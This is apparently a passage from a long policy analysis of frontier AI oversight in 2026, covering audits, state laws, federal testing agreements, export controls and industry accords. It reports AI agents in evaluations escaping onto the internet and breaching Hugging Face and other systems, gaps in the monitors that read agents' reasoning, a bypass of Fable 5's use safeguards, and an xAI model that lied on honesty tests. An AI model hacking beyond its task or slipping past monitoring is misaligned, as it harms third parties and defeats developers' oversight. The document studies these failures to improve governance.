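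A yearly audit like the one in Illinois would have caught the warning signs only if it happened at the right time. Two months passed between the first message and the attack, so an auditor who visited in March would have found nothing. One who visited in June might have heard about the signs from the team that saw them. But if OpenAI's framework did not promise to monitor agents during evaluations, the auditor would not have had to report the lack of monitoring as a deviation.

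A broader audit, of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose, would have had a better chance because one important gap was easy to find. OpenAI had automated systems that read its agents' reasoning and flagged dangerous behaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. An auditor with no special knowledge of hacking could have asked which activities OpenAI monitored and why it left out agents it had told to practise attacks.

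OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it was using in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. By then OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from its investigation, so the July version might have been slower. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked for SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger protection against models that get around internal security controls.

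The Anthropic cases seem easier to prevent. If the test environments were misconfigured, a second person checking each one before use might well have found the mistake. A yearly audit might have found the breaches in old logs, perhaps before Anthropic disclosed them, but only after the damage was done. A standard for securing model weights would have been largely irrelevant, because the agents were breaking into other organisations' systems. The same probably applies to Meta's case, if The Next Web is right that it was a similar breakout.

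### Stolen weights and copied answers

None of these incidents involved a confirmed theft of model weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because skilled intruders can go unnoticed for years and SB 53 does not require developers to report a theft that injures no one.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six China-based AI companies had run large-scale campaigns to extract the abilities of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In distillation, a company collects large numbers of another model's answers and trains its own model on them, without needing access to the other model's weights.

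Even storing the weights at SL5 would not prevent distillation if the developer sold the model's answers to anyone with an account. The developer would need to recognise suspicious customers and cut them off. An auditor could check whether it tries to, but SB 53's security clause covers only unreleased weights, so a developer's framework could satisfy the clause without mentioning distillation. A distilled copy is usually less complete than a stolen model, so developers still have a reason to guard the weights, but a company that can get most of what it wants from the answers has less need to steal the weights.

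### Who decides whether a company broke its own rules

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Critics said that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Gallagher reports that OpenAI announced "associated safeguards" in the introduction to its safety report but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that the misalignment safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

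Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, its reply has a weakness, because a safeguard that depends on an ability the company can't reliably measure may never apply, however capable the model becomes.

The dispute with Google was over which model Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3, ran on. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, and it scored 84.6 per cent on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that additional evaluations had confirmed it was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on that model before it was announced, which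 the timing makes plausible but does not prove.

Gallagher also describes a clearer breach, at xAI in 2025. One week after its framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The numerical limit made this breach easy to see. But when a later xAI model scored 49 per cent, outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had made it more honest or had merely aimed for a score under the limit.

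These disputes were about capabilities and testing, so a weight-security standard would not have changed them. Compliance audits are designed for such disputes. An auditor could check Google's records to see which model Deep Think used, and could judge whether OpenAI's interpretation was reasonable. In Illinois, however, the auditor's findings might come months after the release.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR used extensive internal data, and an outsider with only the public report would have struggled to reach the second conclusion. The review concerned AI research, not the security of weights, but companies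 use similar thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger security.

Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR discloses in its companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though not METR's main conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the details would have shown competitors how to speed up their own research and increased the risks METR was worried about. That is a fair reason to withhold the details from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator that can protect confidential information.

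## May to October 2026: the federal government relies on agreements

METR could study OpenAI and Anthropic from the inside in 2026 because both companies gave it access. Federal testers also need a developer's permission to examine a frontier model before release, because no statute requires developers to submit their models for testing. But two federal powers can bind a company without its consent. The Commerce Department controls exports, and the Pentagon chooses its suppliers. The government used both powers against Anthropic in 2026.

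### CAISI's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST, tests frontier models for the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements, and CAISI renegotiated the older two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports.

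The agreements allow tests before and after release. Developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, and specialists from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce. When a model refuses a request, the tester learns mainly how well the refusal works. Testing without safeguards shows roughly what a thief could do with the model, since someone who had stolen the weights could train the refusals away. CAISI concentrates on what models can do in hacking, biology and chemistry, so its results provide little information about the security of the weights.

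Suppose CAISI finds that the next model from Larkfield, the imaginary developer, can help a novice make a nerve agent. CAISI can tell Larkfield and warn other agencies, but it can't order Larkfield to delay the release, because Congress has never given it that power. Congress also had not given CAISI a permanent legal basis when the new agreements were signed in May, although some members had drafted bills to do so.

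Larkfield might well delay the release anyway. If someone later used the model to kill people, a record of the government's warning would be very damaging to the company in court. Customers and investors could also press Larkfield to delay, but only if they knew about the warning. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI published some findings on its own initiative but stopped in 2026, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

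CAISI also has little money and unstable leadership. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The free computing that METR used in its investigation at OpenAI was worth about 4 per cent of CAISI's yearly budget. In April CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now acting director.

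The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff now report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials cited in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. The critics' fear seems reasonable because the centre no longer publishes its results, so outsiders would have no earlier version to compare with the final one.

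Meta was not among the five companies with agreements, although Tom's Hardware wrote in May that every major American frontier laboratory was taking part. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House publicly called on Meta in late June to submit its models. A company that stays out therefore risks some embarrassment, which is a weak sanction for a developer that expects a bad result.

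### The June order and its classified threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The administration was already considering whether officials should vet such models before release. An early draft of an executive order would have made vetting mandatory, and a later one gave the government 90 days with each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but backed out hours beforehand. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says he reportedly changed his mind after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

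Trump signed a reduced version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The full text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defines "covered frontier models" as those whose hacking ability passes a threshold, which officials measure with a classified set of tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. CAISI does not appear in the order, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role in this part.

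Larkfield can look up the operation count in the state laws, but the federal threshold is classified, so it has to ask the government whether its model is covered. The tests can catch a cheap model that is very good at hacking, but they would miss one that is mediocre at hacking and excellent at designing pathogens.

If Larkfield chooses to take part, it can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to what the order calls "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Larkfield and the government would choose these partners together. The public may get the model considerably later, although news reports usually describe the 30 days as the month before public release.

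The order requires protections for models while the government has access to them, including measures against hackers and disloyal staff. It sets no requirements for how Larkfield protects its own copy. The Congressional Research Service points out that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers.

A related presidential memorandum of 5 June is more relevant to the security of model weights. It directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI, which could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. RAND expected developers to need this kind of help to defend against the most capable states. But the memorandum doesn't require companies to reach any level of protection.

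Under section 3(c) of the order, the scheme does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to what section 3 authorises, so it is not a promise that the government won't block releases. The government keeps its existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

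The administration finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and invited companies to a meeting on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor's sources said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day. The White House has kept the document confidential, so a company that was not briefed may have to decide whether to join without having read it.

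Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered in September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and had found the process "productive". He didn't say what the reviewers tested or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

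On 9 September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A columnist defends the secrecy in Semafor's *View: The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, arguing that the scheme can't certify a model as safe because nobody knows how to do that yet. He says its real use is to give the government a head start on new abilities in cyberattack and defence, which it would naturally want to keep to itself.

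This is a good reason to classify the test questions and results, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, and a hostile state could learn which attacks now work. It is a much weaker reason to hide the procedure, since publishing how a company applies, what access it must give and what officials may do with a bad result would not help anyone carry out an attack.

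### How the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5

No federal official can fine Larkfield for declining to join either scheme, but officials can act against its model under other laws, as Anthropic found in June.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the directive applied both inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic reportedly could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the department relied on national security export controls.

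Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. It considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's view. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice also quoted by Willison (2026). Customers began to regain access to Fable 5 the next day, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

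The government therefore acted through an export control directive to a single company. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known time the United States has used export powers in this way. The directive resembles the letters the Commerce Department sends to tell one exporter that a particular product now needs a licence, but it is unclear which provision of the export rules the department invoked.

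The directive left Americans free to use the models, but it worked as a general ban because Anthropic could not separate its American users from the rest. A developer that had verified every customer's nationality might have kept serving its American customers, although it would still have had to lock out its foreign engineers. Export powers are therefore a blunt way to stop a dangerous release, and their effect depends partly on how the company manages its user accounts.

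They also did not improve the security of model weights in this case. The directive responded to a weakness in the safeguards on use. Unlike Biden's abandoned export rule, it gave Anthropic no published standard to meet to get the models back.

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic obviously had an interest in saying so that week, but its argument for a statutory process is sound, because a company can't prepare for a rule that it first learns of in a letter on a Friday evening.

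The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension might affect companies' willingness to comply with the June order. Larkfield might share its next model early to avoid a surprise after launch, or withhold it for fear of giving officials a reason to act. Even before the framework was final, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed as an open question whether the scheme was truly voluntary.

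### The Pentagon as a customer

The government's other binding power comes from being a buyer. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. The designation bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology. A federal judge later called the move "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still open in May.

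A company given the label could lose a great deal of business, so the label is a stronger threat than a public request to join a testing scheme. But the Pentagon used it in a dispute over safeguards that Anthropic wanted to keep, and nothing in the reported dispute concerned badly protected weights. A developer deciding how much to spend on security would learn little from the episode beyond the risk of a dispute with the Pentagon.

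The government can promote security more directly through procurement. Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to add that framework to its contract rules. Such requirements bind a supplier once they appear in its contract. If Larkfield sold the Pentagon a model on those terms, it would have to meet a level of protection set by someone else, which no state law requires. It could ignore the framework if it sold nothing to the Pentagon. Depending on how the Pentagon writes the terms, Larkfield might also be able to strengthen security only for the copy that military users use, leaving the copy for everyone else unchanged.

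### The accord of 29 September

After escapes and break-ins by AI agents over the summer, Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, was not among the six.

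*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), published by The Western Journal, a partisan outlet, reproduces the commitments. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that ensure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Each also promises that an internal team will check that the controls work, that an "independent external auditor or evaluator" will then assess the same thing, and that an independent board committee will receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

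The promise about hacking addresses the summer's incidents more directly than any American statute does. If OpenAI had fully kept it in July, its agents would not have reached Hugging Face. But none of the four commitments mentions protecting model weights from theft.

The external assessment sounds like the audit that Illinois will require from 2028, but the accord leaves most of the details to the companies.

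| | Assessment under the accord | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|
| When | No date or frequency | Every year from 2028 |
| What the outsider checks | Whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Whether the company met the Act's risk management and disclosure duties, including its own framework |
| Who gets the findings | A committee of the company's board | The board is free to see them; the public and the state get a redacted report |
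| Penalty for skipping it | None | Up to $1 million for a first violation |

The accord is the more demanding of the two in one respect, because its assessor should check whether the controls work "as intended" and not only whether the company followed its plan. But the company decides what the controls are intended to do. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices.

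The accord can't be enforced because it is neither a statute nor a regulation and sets no penalty. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called it morally binding. By early November his administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises. If Larkfield had signed and then never hired an assessor, no federal official could have punished it for breaking the accord.

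State law offers a partial way round this, because California could enforce the promise if Larkfield copied it into its published framework.

The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy. It is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Counting from the announcement, the deadline is about 1 February 2027.

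### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the signatories had already promised more outside scrutiny. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having third-party evaluators work inside it. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could catch warning signs that a yearly audit misses. An evaluator based at OpenAI with access to internal messages would have had a fair chance of hearing in May about agents that had got online. Embedded evaluators could also examine a model before its release without delaying the release, because they could do the work during training.

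The weakness is that companies still control the terms of outside evaluations. The Associated Press reports that developers can limit outside evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. They can also restrict what an evaluator publishes, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment. An evaluator that wants to work with the company again has some reason to soften its criticism. A legal right of access would help, as would a rule requiring companies to explain publicly why they ended an evaluator's work.

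### The case for compulsion and the case against

The administration keeps these agreements voluntary mainly for the sake of speed. In the June order, Trump refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and he had postponed the May version because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead (Newsday, 2026). Officials also believe that the country must stay ahead of China. At the signing of the accord, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

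A month-long review would slow a company only if it had to stop other work while officials examined the model. Much of the review could run alongside the developer's own tests. The main delay would come if reviewers found a serious problem, which is when a delay is most useful. The voluntary system can also disrupt business. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks after they had begun to rely on it, and a review before launch might have found the flaw before anyone depended on the model.

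A better argument against compulsion is that the tests aren't good enough yet. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He said that even when an agent books a flight, checking only that the booking is correct can miss a serious mistake made along the way. A law that made release depend on such tests might block harmless models and allow dangerous ones. That isn't a reason to oppose requiring developers to give testers access, though, because testers are more likely to improve their methods if they can study every frontier model.

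Critics' first concern about the voluntary system is who takes part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to participate, if officials define covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short to find the risks. Refusals by major developers would do the most harm, because a company that suspects its model will do badly has the most reason to decline. The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars, which government researchers crash-test before publishing the data and setting national safety standards.

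Some people distrust official discretion more than they distrust the companies. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that giving officials a say in who gets early access to models could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic's experience in March lends weight to his warning. But the Pentagon acted without any mandatory vetting law, so keeping vetting voluntary does not remove the risk. A statute could reduce the risk by setting the criteria in advance, requiring officials to give written reasons and letting companies appeal to a court.

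Mandatory testing would also need more funding. CAISI took more than a year and a half to complete its first 40 or so assessments, working with developers that had agreed to cooperate. If Congress made testing mandatory but left the budget at $10 million, either finished models would probably have to wait for review or the reviews would be rushed, and companies could reasonably complain about either.

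## September 2026: California regulates auditors without requiring audits

The White House accord of 29 September lets each company decide who counts as an independent auditor. California had begun setting its own rules on this on 9 September, when Newsom signed two bills. Assembly Bill 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state, and Senate Bill 813 lets the state designate expert assessors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor or an IVO, so Larkfield, the imaginary developer, would not have to do anything to comply.

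Nine days later, in Executive Order N-9-26, Newsom sped up both laws and asked experts whether California should require outside checks. In November they recommended that it should.

### Registration for every compliance auditor

AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The requirement extends beyond frontier models. A firm would have to register to check whether a chatbot has the child-safety features California requires, or whether Larkfield follows its framework. A laboratory that only measures what a model can do probably wouldn't have to register, because it does not examine the company's controls.

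To register, an auditor gives its name and contact details, any certifications it holds, the California laws under which it works and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It must also file a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and gives the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. AB 1405 requires no examination or minimum experience. The register will work more like a directory than a licensing scheme, although the agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules.

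Those rules are stricter about conflicts of interest. A registered auditor may not:

- audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie could reasonably be expected to impair its independence
- evaluate its own work, such as an approval system it designed for Larkfield
- assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the matter under audit
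- let a member of the audit team seek or accept a job with the company during the audit

An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the company within 12 months after the audit. The final text prohibits only negotiating for a job during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report on Larkfield and apply for a job there a few days later. Even this narrower rule will be hard to enforce, because an auditor can hope for a job without mentioning it.

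AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as having met the state's independence standards if they follow their profession's own rules on independence and competence. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. These provisions make it easier for the large accounting firms to enter the market.

The audit report must describe the audit's scope and results, the evidence behind them, and whether the company followed the internal safety standards within that scope. For each deficiency, the auditor should suggest a remedy where appropriate. The report must also disclose what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. Disclosing these gaps is valuable because a reader who knows that Larkfield withheld its access logs can discount a favourable finding about its weights.

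But the auditor only has to give the report to the company. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, unlike the Illinois law, which will require large frontier developers to release a redacted version of their audit reports.

### Designation for a few

SB 813 creates a second, voluntary tier. An assessor that wants the IVO label must show the Government Operations Agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks, enough qualified staff and a way to manage conflicts of interest. The company being assessed may pay the assessor market rates, but payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Poor cybersecurity is among the grounds it must consider, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

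Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could test the same Larkfield model differently and reach different conclusions without breaking a rule. An earlier version of the bill would have had the state develop standards for assessing AI models, according to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final law calls for the agency to convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards and report to the legislature.

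An IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's methods and any relevant changes in its governance or funding. It need not contain findings about the developers the IVO has assessed, so the legislature could read it without learning whether Larkfield protects its weights.

### What an audit is worth in court

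The original bill would have rewarded developers who volunteered for certification. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person rebutted that presumption. The legislature removed this provision. Under the final text, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

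According to a law-firm guide published by Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That seems right for a good audit. Suppose thieves steal Larkfield's weights and use the model to attack a hospital, which then sues Larkfield. A recent audit that found the approval system working would help Larkfield argue that it had been careful.

An audit could also hurt the company. If the auditor had recommended stronger controls and Larkfield had ignored the advice, the hospital's lawyers would want the jury to see the report. AB 1405 requires auditors to suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate, so a report may show which dangers the company knew about. Developers with weak security probably need audits most, but this risk gives them a reason not to commission one voluntarily.

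BSA, a trade group for software companies, opposed the IVO scheme for different reasons. It argued that policymakers should first decide where independent verification is necessary, and that an early scheme could favour particular methods before they had matured. It also worried that people would come to expect a state-designated assessor even where other forms of accountability suited the problem better. The first point is fair, because the state is building a way to recognise auditors before it has decided what anyone must have audited. But if the state required audits first, the duty could take effect before anyone was ready to carry them out. Illinois reduced that risk by delaying its audit requirement until 2028.

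### What the executive order sped up

Order N-9-26 changed only the agency's deadlines, because a governor can tell a state agency to finish early but can't move up the start date that the legislature set for a ban.

| Step | Date in the statute | Date after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and application rules for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Register of AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
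| Ban on unregistered compliance auditors | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

Mondaq gives both May and December 2027 for the register. December is more likely, because *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) also gives 1 December for the main work on the register and 1 May only for the IVO criteria. If the agency meets these dates, both schemes will be running when the Illinois audit requirement begins in January 2028, and a developer that needs an auditor for Illinois could start with California's list.

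The order also gave state officials and a group of outside experts until 16 November to advise on changes to the law. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the proposals they had to consider:

- placing an IVO inside each frontier developer's laboratory for regular audits
- having the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file verified to standards an IVO considers adequate
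- creating a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would test on an ongoing basis
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control, as in the attack on Hugging Face

The order put no immediate duty on companies. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) points out that the third proposal revived an idea from SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

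### What the experts recommended

The four outside experts were Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under Biden; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and the design of legal systems for AI; Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. The Government Operations Agency consulted them and the Office of Emergency Services, and wrote the final report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Newsom released it on 18 November.

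Its proposals would have the state set mandatory standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed IVOs would turn these standards into test procedures and continuously assess developers, with sufficient access to their models. They would also give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. In Illinois, by contrast, a developer may redact sensitive security findings even in the copy it shows officials.

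It is not yet clear which companies the standards would apply to. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "all AI companies", while UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. Covering only major developers seems more workable, because continuously assessing every company that builds an AI product would require far more auditors than are likely to exist for years.

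CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes other parts of the package. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could limit the use of AI to design new AI.

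If a developer refused to contain a dangerous model, officials could order a shutdown. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. This emergency power would not require developers to get permission before an ordinary release.

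The report suggests funding CalCompute, a planned public computing cloud, with a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. This could work against the report's other proposals. Even if audits were compulsory and a developer could not avoid the surcharge altogether, it would pay less if it bought a shorter and shallower audit.

None of this binds anyone unless the legislature acts. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

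### Four levels of assurance

It is hard to tell from the word "audit" in a statute how much an auditor will see. Brundage, Dreksler and their co-authors try to fix this in *Frontier AI Auditing* with four AI Assurance Levels. The auditor's access to the company's systems, records and staff should grow with the level and the scope of the audit. Larkfield's rule that two people must approve every copy of its weights can illustrate the levels.

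**AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. For example, Larkfield might provide a list of approved copies of one model, and the auditor would check that each entry had two names.

**AAL-2** requires the auditor to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. The auditor might take the records directly from the storage servers, interview the engineers and include models that only Larkfield's staff use. It could then find a copy missing from the company's list.

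**AAL-3** requires the auditor to assume even less. In this example, the auditor might have to establish that the server records were complete and unaltered.

At **AAL-4**, the auditor can rule out materially significant deception. The auditor would need good evidence that Larkfield had no undisclosed second set of servers.

Brundage and colleagues would start with AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and have the leading companies move up to AAL-2 soon. The two higher levels are not yet feasible, so they want those companies to help develop them through early trials. METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how far current practice is from AAL-4. It was unusually deep, but it relied on transcripts OpenAI supplied, so METR could not have ruled out that OpenAI had omitted some.

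AAL-2 would probably catch most ordinary failures, such as an engineer copying weights without approval or a monitoring system that leaves out the riskiest tests. It would be weaker against a company that set out to mislead its auditor. A law could reasonably require AAL-2 soon, as long as officials did not present the result as proof that the company had hidden nothing.

The proposal has many prominent supporters, but several of its authors work for organisations that test or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organisations would presumably gain work if audits became compulsory. The listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in the paper.

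### Auditing without an agreed standard

On 1 December Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told a Washington conference that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standard. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Keith (2026) reports his remarks in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

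An auditor needs no international standard to check whether Larkfield followed its own rule that two people approve each copy of the weights, or kept its promise to test every model before release, so his objection is weak for those parts of an audit. It is strong when the auditor has to judge whether Larkfield's security is good enough, because that requires a standard for what counts as enough. Judging whether a model is safe to release raises the same problem, and the methods for doing so are less settled.

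AB 1405 only partly answers him. It requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", wording that allows for there being none. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the California laws, argues in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that there is already something to build on. It calls NIST's voluntary 2023 framework for managing AI risks the only generally recognised one. ISO also has a standard for managing AI, ISO 42001. Both are mainly about how an organisation manages risk, so a company could have excellent meetings, records and lines of responsibility and still keep its model weights on a server that a competent criminal could break into.

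Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help improve standards, because auditors would see which practices fail. This is a good reason to start audits before the standards are complete. It also suggests that auditors should first verify facts and promises, and judge adequacy only when there is a published level to compare with. An early audit that mixed the two could make a company's weak security plan appear adequate.

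### Who is qualified, and what it costs

An auditor of a frontier developer needs to understand machine learning, network security and auditing, and few organisations have all three kinds of expertise. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects few qualified candidates at first in Illinois. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations subcontract or form consortia, so that, for example, an accounting firm could run the audit while security specialists attacked the network and a research group examined the model. They also want an accreditation programme with several grades and separate endorsements for specialities, from which a buyer would learn more than from California's register.

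The shortage of auditors matters less if the law requires less auditing. Illinois will require one compliance audit a year from each of a handful of large developers, which a few good teams could probably manage. The November recommendations call for testing throughout training, development and deployment, which might require a permanent team for each company. California's definition of an audit also extends well beyond frontier models, so auditors with the right skills may find easier work outside frontier AI. Virginia is moving more slowly. A state law passed this year directs a commission to study how to license AI auditors and to recommend legislation.

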